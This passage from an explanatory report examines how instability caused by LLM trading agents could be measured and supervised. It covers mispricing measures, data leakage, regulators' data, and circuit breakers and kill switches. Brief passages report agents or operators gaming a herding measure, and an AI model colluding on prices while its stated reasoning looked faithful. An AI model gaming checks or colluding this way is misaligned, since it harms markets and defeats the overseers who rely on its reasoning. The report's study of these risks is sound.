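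Noise matters more when a limit on trading has to react to each day's total. With 10 million clients, the limit worked as well as one based on exact figures, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, false triggers restricted trading on an extra 23 per cent of days. The calculations assume that platforms run the protocol correctly and don't cover every way platforms might collude to uncover private data.

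### A test inside its own model

The index and the simulation use the same price formula. In the simulation, the agents' push on a price is Y × σ × the square root of their outstanding orders. The index, apart from its loop gain, is Y × σ × the square root of their typical daily orders. It therefore approximates the usual size of the push, and it is meant to forecast the extremes of that same push. Some of its success comes from this shared formula, so its advantage over provider concentration might shrink in a market with a different one.

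Kohli acknowledges most of the simulation's other limits. The simulation contains only large US stocks, all with the same market value, and no bonds, currencies or less liquid assets, where orders would move prices more. Other investors appear only through the price formula. In reality, some might buy what the agents sell, while others might sell ahead of them. LLM agents might also be correlated in ways the model leaves out, for example by retrieving the same documents. The agents' share of the market is assumed, and the welfare measure covers only five years and ignores benefits of advice other than returns.

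Some results also rest on few runs. A baseline that appears to be the same in two experiments has a tail loss of 141 basis points over three runs in one and 195 over four in the other. The work comes from a single independent researcher, who used Claude to help with the literature search, software and writing. Independent replication would be valuable, and Kohli has released the code and raw results. A stronger test would fix the index's formula in advance and apply it to a market that someone else built, with real LLM agents and a different price rule.

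## When do the measures mislead?

Every measure of mispricing depends on the value the analyst assigns to the asset. Kohli's fragility index does not require that value, but its reliability, like that of the other measures, depends on the runs and agents used to compute it.

### If the assumed value is wrong

The share in the ten-period example was worth 100. The table recalculates three measures from the same prices, using other values.

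| Assumed value | RD | RAD | RDMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.205 | 0.275 | 0.90 |
| 120 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 140 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

If the fundamental value is set at 120, RD almost vanishes because the overpriced and underpriced periods cancel out. RAD hardly changes between 100 and 140, so it doesn't show that overpriced periods account for 87 per cent of the total at 100 and only 51 per cent at 120. A small mistake is enough to move the fundamental value from 100 to 120. For a share that pays a fixed amount forever, assuming an interest rate of 4.17 per cent instead of 5 would do it.

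A test for mispricing jointly tests whether the market prices the asset correctly and whether the analyst has the right model of its value. If the price differs from the model's estimate, the market could be wrong or the model could be. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Collecting more prices doesn't solve it, because both explanations fit the same prices.

Laboratory markets remove the doubt about future payments, but a high RD still doesn't prove that agents forecast badly. In a bubble that grows only at the interest rate, everyone's forecasts can come true. Saxena and colleagues calculate an RD of 3.62 for one such bubble, higher than the 2.40 for the human groups.

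Another test of the forecasts does not use the fundamental value. It fits a line that predicts the actual price from each agent's forecasts. An unbiased agent's line should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. By this test, 81 per cent of GPT-4.1's agents were biased, although the model's average RD was 0.00. Only 22 per cent of o3's agents were biased, even though its markets always formed bubbles. The o3 figure may be too low, because large price swings make bias harder to detect.

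Some measures, such as the 58 per cent fall from 190 to 80, don't depend on what the share is worth. But the size of the fall doesn't show whether it was a crash or an overdue correction.

### What six runs can rule out

If a market forms a bubble with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the bubble rate after n runs without a bubble.

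| Runs, all without a bubble | Bubble rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

Several of the models Saxena and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, formed no bubbles in six markets each. That count alone is consistent with a bubble rate of up to 39 per cent for both models, but the prices provide more information. Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 every time, which makes a high bubble rate seem unlikely. GPT-4o Mini's prices peaked at an average of 58 per cent above the asset's value, so a bubble in a seventh market would be less surprising.

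Adding agents to each run doesn't make up for having few runs. In the song experiment of Hashemi and colleagues, 720 agents who see the same running counts produce one outcome, so eight worlds provide only eight observations. But the 1,440 agents in the independent world don't affect each other, so one such world is enough for a fairly precise baseline.

Averages over a few runs can also be very imprecise. When AI advisers managed 5 per cent of Kohli's simulated market, their tail loss across three pairs of runs was 1.82 ± 0.79 times that of the conventional adviser. The true ratio could be close to 1 or as high as 2.6, even though both runs in each pair used the same underlying returns. The effect of varying the agents' rule settings was measured with 18 pairs, and its margin was only 6 percentage points.

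The number of models tested also matters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* checked its risk floor by repeatedly drawing between two and eight models from its panel of seven. The results matched the formula, but redrawing the same seven models can't show how others would behave.

### Agents that know the experiment

Economists published the forecasting experiment in 2008, so the LLMs' training data may describe it. Saxena and colleagues checked for this data leakage in two ways. They searched the agents' written justifications for telltale words, such as the original experimenters' names. They also gave each model the instructions and asked it five times to identify the experiment, its main result and the height of the bubbles.

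| Model | Telltale words | Named the experiment | Knew the main result | Knew the bubbles' height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ten other models | No | No | No | No |

The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in o3's 1,800 justifications, in passages about how to maximise earnings. When asked how high the bubbles were, the models generally guessed between 100 and 300, but the real figure was close to 1,000.

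Saxena and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't drive their main results, since no model reproduced the human prices. This is good evidence that the bubbles weren't copied from memory, but weaker evidence about the calm markets. Four of the five models that recognised something had an average price within about 1 per cent of 60. A model trained on the paper may have learned to avoid bubbles, but capable models can also calculate that value themselves. Changing the dividend, the interest rate and the cover story would help to show whether leakage or calculation explains the calm markets.

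Models can also recall real market history from their training data. *StockBench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly described how Apple's share price moved in 2021 without searching the web. *Profit Mirage* (2025) compared the performance of five published trading-agent designs before and after October 2023, when the training data of their underlying model, GPT-4o, ended. The market rose by similar amounts in the two test periods (13.8 per cent before and 13.4 per cent after), but all five designs did much worse in the later one. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) fell by 56 per cent even for TradingAgents, which *Profit Mirage* describes as less affected by such recall.

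Hiding names and dates is one remedy. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests agents with stock names, dates, both or neither hidden, then makes ten attempts to recover the hidden identities. In one of its examples, the agent's behaviour depended on the stock's ticker symbol rather than the data.

Shared memories could especially distort measures of instability. If all agents remember that a crash began on a certain date, they may sell just before it, which would look like herding or foresight. The TwinMarket simulation described earlier gave GPT-4o agents real news from 2023, so at least part of its test period came before the model's cut-off. The simulated index may have followed the real one partly because the agents remembered what happened.

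### How far behind are the models?

The leading models in December 2026 included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The main studies used older ones.

| Study | Newest or best-known models tested | Major versions behind |
|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 2–3 |
| Henning and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 |
| Hansen and Lee | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 |
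| Saxena and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-3-Flash | 1 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |
| *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* | GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |
| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 |

Version numbers understate the gap when a study used a small model, such as a Mini or a nano. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues queried their models in March and April 2024, more than two and a half years before the end of 2026.

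As results age, they can overstate or understate an effect in current models. Herding on songs fell as models became more capable, so the published figures probably overstate it for current models. The correlation between models' remainders (the part of their trades that doesn't correct the price) rose with capability, so those figures may be too low. Bubbles came from models of middling capability, not the weakest or the strongest, so age could bias those results either way.

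Older results can still matter. An operator running thousands of agents may well choose a small, cheap model over the most capable one.

Old experiments may be impossible to repeat. Saxena and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface accepts a seed, a number that makes random answers mostly repeatable, while Google's doesn't. If a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't rerun the test. They can keep running models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3-14B, which is a good reason to include at least one in every study.

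### Similarity that the set-up creates

Prompting LLMs to act like people, as many simulations do, can make the models more alike. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared different models' answers to 1,310 questionnaire items. When the models were prompted to simulate humans, the typical variance between their answers was 0.34, which is 61 per cent lower than the 0.87 with a neutral prompt.

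A similar change among trading agents would greatly reduce the effective number of agents. Suppose the agents' shared variance is 0.3, and a prompt reduces their individual variance from 0.87 to 0.34. Their correlation rises from 0.3 / 1.17 = 0.26 to 0.3 / 0.64 = 0.47. A very large population would then count as about two independent agents instead of four, although neither the models nor the market had changed.

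*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a related tendency towards an "average persona". In one example, both people's and the LLM's choices peak at 33, 50 and 66, but the LLM chooses other numbers much less often than people do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found less variety among LLM agents than among people. In the positive-feedback market, some people started from the latest price and added the trend, while others adjusted their forecasts gradually. The LLM agents had no distinct group that added the trend to the latest price.

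How much agents remember can affect both how the market behaves and whether a measure can be estimated. The GPT-4 agents that could see only one earlier round of their reasoning also failed to settle in the positive-feedback market. With negative feedback, their forecasts stayed so far from the price that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues couldn't estimate how strongly the agents followed trends. But Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in 56 of 58 runs across nine combinations of memory and temperature. The same setting may therefore have a large effect on one model and little on another.

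The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. For example, an instruction to look for curved trends brought bubbles back in about half of the runs. By contrast, *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) varied the prompt in an epidemic simulation and found that the model's behaviour was robust to the changes, though it notes that such tests can become prohibitively expensive.

Some prompts may also suggest the behaviour the experiment is meant to detect. In the song experiment, agents under strong influence read that the list was sorted by recommendations. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned popularity in every log, under both weak and strong influence. The agents may have been following the crowd, or they may have assumed that any number in a prompt is there to be used. Showing other agents a meaningless number beside each title would help distinguish these explanations.

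Identical copies create a simpler problem, because their effective number can depend on how the experimenter configured them. Saxena and colleagues gave each copy of an open-weight model a different seed in every period. If all six copies had started with the same prompt and seed, they should have made the same first forecast, seen the same history and continued to agree. Their effective number would then have been one.

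### Thresholds that agents can see

A threshold can change behaviour once agents know about it. In the first section's example, bad news takes 5 off a share price, and a loop gain of 0.6 extends the fall to 12.5. Suppose the exchange announces that it will halt trading after a fall of 15. Agents that fear being unable to sell may sell sooner as the price approaches that level, which economists call the magnet effect. If this raises the loop gain to 0.7, the total fall would be 5 / 0.3 = 16.7, enough to trigger the halt. Without the announcement, the fall would have stopped at 12.5.

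Agents that reason far enough ahead may react to a known price limit before the price gets close to it. Saxena and colleagues show this for the hidden cap on forecasts. If every agent forecasts 1,000, the price is only 955. If agents know that and expect at most 955 next period, the price today is (955 + 3) / 1.05, or about 913. Expecting at most 913 then gives 872, and so on down to 60. Perfectly rational agents would therefore abandon a bubble as soon as they learned of the cap. A known ceiling would be useful in that case, but similar reasoning could make agents rush to sell while the price is still above a known floor.

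The LLM agents behaved differently. o3-mini's prices peaked near the cap and then took almost 14 periods to halve. These agents could only forecast, not sell, so the experiment doesn't show how traders would react to a halt. More capable agents might also reason further ahead.

Kohli cites a 2004 model by Danielsson and colleagues in which uniform limits on risk make prices more volatile. In Kohli's own simulation, giving agents different rule settings roughly halved tail losses, which is consistent with that model. But the simulated agents follow fixed rules and can't learn where a limit lies. Direct evidence on how LLM agents respond to a published instability threshold is hard to find.

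Agents or their operators can also satisfy a measure without reducing the risk. LSV counts trades regardless of their size. If 50 agents sell 100 shares each and 50 others buy one share each, LSV is −0.04, which suggests no herding, even though the agents sell a net 4,950 shares. Replacing one model provider with ten would improve a concentration index, but it left tail losses unchanged in Kohli's simulation.

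### What a validation study should report

Many published studies leave out basic details. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 LLM trading systems in *Agentic Trading*. Only 50 of the studies reported separating their data by time to prevent leakage, and only 47 explained how orders were executed. The reviewers also found no studies of how large numbers of these agents together affect a market.

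A study that aims to validate a measure of instability should report:

- The measure under several plausible fundamental values, alongside at least one measure that needs no such value.
- The result of every run, with a confidence interval that treats the run, not the agent, as the unit of observation.
- The exact model versions, query dates, prompts, seeds, and memory, temperature and reasoning settings.
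- Whether the models recognise the experiment, and what happens in a disguised version.
- Results with paraphrased prompts. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) does this for simulated health behaviour, and separately asks the models about the relationships that their behaviour should reproduce. This helps to show whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from not acting on it.
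- Results when agents can't see each other's actions, and when other models replace some of them. Xia and colleagues recommend such swaps to check whether a result depends on one particular team of agents.
- Results with the alarm threshold hidden from the agents and with it visible to them.

Running every combination would be too expensive for most studies. It is cheaper to vary one setting at a time in a small model, then retest the settings that matter most in the models that operators use.

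## What can regulators and platforms measure now?

Outside the laboratory, the measures depend on records that many different organisations keep, and no one of them has all the data.

| Data | Who has it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and order books | The public | Volatility, drawdown, depth, tests for explosive growth |
| Trades by account | Exchanges and supervisors | LSV, traders' inventories |
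| Labels for AI agents | Firms that run the agents | Herding among agents, agents' share of trading |
| Model behind each agent | The same firms and their model providers | Provider concentration, similarity within and between model families |
| Agents' inputs, messages and memory | The same firms and agent platforms | Reasons for similar trades, branching ratio from known triggers |

Public prices show how turbulent a market is, but not how much of the turbulence comes from AI agents. Account records reveal more about the source. In 2010, investigators could use them to follow the inventories of the 16 fastest traders. But accounts don't match agents one to one, because a firm may send hundreds of agents' orders through one account, and one agent may trade through several brokers.

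### What a label would add

Suppose 100 AI agents all sell the same stock while 1,000 other traders split evenly between buying and selling it. With p at 0.5, the LSV herding measure is 0.03 across all 1,100 traders, about the same as the average for US pension funds, but 0.46 among the agents alone. Without labels identifying the agents' accounts, a supervisor with perfect account records would see nothing unusual.

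Some partial labels for AI agents exist. Robinhood could count the customers who had opened accounts for their own AI agents, but that count excludes agents using ordinary accounts. In the EU, firms that report a trade to regulators must give a code for any algorithm that made the decision, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm is an LLM. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), financial institutions will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. If they attached that information to each order, it would serve as a label.

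For now, officials rely mainly on surveys. Business Quarter reports results from a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions. Fewer firms had agents with "conditional autonomy" (22 per cent) or broad autonomy (2 per cent).

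These figures show what share of firms have adopted agents, but not how many orders those agents place. The 2 per cent of firms could account for almost none of the trading in a market or for a large part of it. Calculating Kohli's fragility index requires the variability of the agents' combined orders, which no survey of this kind provides.

### Which model, and what had it read?

Ren and colleagues point out that providers update hosted models, so a firm may not know whether the version placing its orders is the one it tested. To calculate provider concentration, a supervisor would need each agent's model and version at the time of each trade. An annual list would miss an overnight update that changed thousands of agents at once.

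Logs of what agents read could help to separate imitation from a shared news feed, but existing rules don't guarantee that firms keep them. Ren and colleagues compare several:

- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and requires firms to keep the logs for at least six months. Algorithmic trading isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so the duty may not apply to trading agents.
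- US rules protect brokers' electronic records against undetected changes. They cover the firm's books, not an agent's internal record of its work.
- The US guidance on model risk that took effect in April 2026 leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope.

None of these settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, the documents it retrieved or changes to its memory.

Even complete logs leave some uncertainty about causes. In one test that Ren and colleagues describe, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model and task. An operator who removes an input and replays the decision once therefore can't tell whether a different answer comes from the removal or from chance. In the earlier example, an agent orders in 60 per cent of replays when it can see a trade and 20 per cent when it can't. The estimated effect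 of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.2 with ten replays of each kind, and 0.06 with 100 of each.

### Herding measures and live trades

Researchers could already apply a standard herding measure to real trades by AI agents, since some agents trade in public. In Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and anyone can check such trades on a blockchain. Yet a November 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied LSV or the correlation between agents' positions to live agent trading. The evidence on herding among AI agents therefore comes almost entirely from laboratories and simulations.

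Six agents would be enough to calculate LSV, but we would learn little from a single decision. With p at 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.156 between the actual and expected shares of buyers.

| Split among six agents | LSV | How often chance gives a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 0.01 | 69% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.18 | 22% |
| 6 to 0 | 0.34 | 3% |

A study would need many trading decisions and would have to account for the dependence between successive decisions by the same six models. Its results would also come from six models in a contest, so they may not apply well to thousands of agents working for paying clients.

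Public blockchain data has gaps too. ASPERN's *Crowding*, a live page about pooled accounts on blockchains, warns that it does not cover positions on centralised exchanges. An agent that sold on a blockchain and bought the same amount on a centralised exchange would look like a seller, even though its overall position hadn't changed.

### What the Bank of England has proposed

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could then amplify volatility in a crisis. She asked whether the financial system could "observe and contain" the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm could use its models properly.

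Breeden suggested research into safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She gave no threshold for triggering them. She also suggested examining whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

*Project Logos* (2026) puts LLM agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, launched the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The plan includes comparing the LLM agents with agents that follow fixed rules, looking for the causes of correlated behaviour and testing interventions. The project is also intended to produce metrics. A simulation can be run repeatedly, unlike a real market, but supervisors will still need data from real agents to know whether the simulated ones resemble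 them.

In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

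Regulators need different data to measure each of his three concerns. Order-book depth is public and would show liquidity disappearing, but finding out whether AI agents had withdrawn it requires labels that identify their orders. Volatility is also public, though the agents' share of it isn't. Collusion is the hardest to detect, even with full logs. In a pricing experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level, so a supervisor who only read the agents' reasoning for signs of collusion could miss it.

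The Bank is now more worried about agents in general. In its latest *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), it wrote that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". But Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited. That leaves some time to collect data on normal behaviour before agents become common in those functions.

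### What the Financial Stability Board monitors

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, usually through surveys of firms. Most of this data collection was voluntary for the firms, and supervisors typically did it as needed rather than on a fixed schedule.

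Few authorities collected data on market correlations that AI might cause. A small number looked for patterns in AI-driven decisions or signs of correlated price movements. A few asked firms to rank herding against other risks from AI, but a firm that sees only its own agents has little basis for judging herding.

The FSB proposes direct and proxy indicators in six areas, including adoption and dependence on outside providers, according to A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors*. The FSB gives most attention to AI providers and suggests indicators of how critical they are, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could replace them. It acknowledges that matching indicators to particular vulnerabilities remains difficult.

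Provider concentration matters if one model fails, but it did not help forecast tail losses in Kohli's simulated economies. Some authorities assess market correlations together with provider concentration, so a supervisor might be too reassured by a low concentration figure.

In June 2026, an FSB consultation (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. They cover governance, the AI lifecycle, cyber and technology risk, and outside providers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). These practices could improve firms' records, but they concern how each firm manages its own systems. Ren and colleagues describe a credit simulation in which every agent passed its own fairness check while the agents as a group disadvantaged some borrowers. Firm-by-firm checks can miss instability in the same way.

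### How a circuit breaker turns a measure into an action

A circuit breaker needs a measure, a baseline, a threshold and a response, all fixed in advance. The US market-wide version compares the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous trading day. The middle column uses an assumed previous close of 6,000.

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt |
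| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | No more trading that day |

From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 per cent threshold stops trading. The rule needs no estimate of fundamental value and no information about who is selling, so it works equally well for people and AI agents. Its baseline also stays fixed during a crash, unlike the five-minute average that failed to trigger a pause in the simulations with a false headline.

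Because the baseline is fixed, the rule does not account for how fast the index falls. A fall of 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, like the E-mini's in 2010, triggers nothing if the index started level with the previous close. If the index had already lost 3 per cent that day, the same fall would take the total loss to 7.9 per cent and halt trading. Exchanges therefore also use rules with shorter windows for individual assets.

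A halt stops trades, but it doesn't change the agents' rules. In 2010, a five-second halt was enough for buyers to return. An LLM agent that decides every 240 seconds would make three or four decisions during a 15-minute halt. The halt could break the feedback if the agents used that time to check whether the news was true, but if they all read the same alarming commentary, they might try to sell more shares when trading resumed.

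If Breeden's idea of a stop for faulty AI models applied only to agents, a real exchange would also need reliable labels identifying their orders as they arrive. To stop only the agents that run on a faulty model, it would need the model version too. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, halting the agents' orders removed the extra fall they had caused, but those orders were already identifiable in the simulation.

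Stopping agents could also make a crash worse if they are buying. In that study, an outside seller sold 733 shares per second, which lowered the price by about $9.20 because value traders bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price fell below value. If AI agents had also bought 200 shares per second, the fall would have been (733 − 200) / 80, or about $6.70. Halting those agents would bring the fall back to about $9.20. An exchange would therefore want to know whether the agents were net buyers or sellers before halting them.

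### Stopping agents that don't trade

Cutting off payments could stop agents that spend money without trading in a market. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing access to networks such as Visa, SWIFT or Stripe could work in practice. Banks and payment networks already block transactions to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules. This only works on agents that need to pay for something, and it's a blunt response to a cascade of opinions or recommendations.

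A platform that runs the agents has gentler options. A song recommender that hides the counts from a sample of its agents, as suggested earlier, could hide them from everyone for a while when the KL divergence between the two groups passes a threshold. The threshold has to allow for chance. With K songs and groups of n and m agents, chance alone produces a divergence of roughly

(K − 1) / 2 × (1/n + 1/m).

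For 48 songs and two groups of 500, that is 0.09. The models in the song experiment averaged 1.19 in the standard set-up, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably detect a cascade of that size without triggering constantly. The platform would need to test the threshold on its own agents, since some songs may be too rare for the formula to be accurate.

A platform whose agents answer each other's messages could monitor the branching ratio, the average number of replies each message triggers, and limit replies to lower it. If the ratio is 1.2, blocking a random quarter of the replies lowers it to 0.9, and the cascade eventually dies out. Agents that retry blocked replies would undo the effect, so the platform would have to limit retries as well.

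Some agents can't safely be switched off. For example, if controllers on an electricity grid all react to the same tariff, switching them off could cause another sudden change in demand. They would need a safe default, such as keeping to their last schedule and returning to normal at different times. A platform can build this default into its own agents, but when a cascade crosses several platforms, there is no central exchange to trigger the halt.
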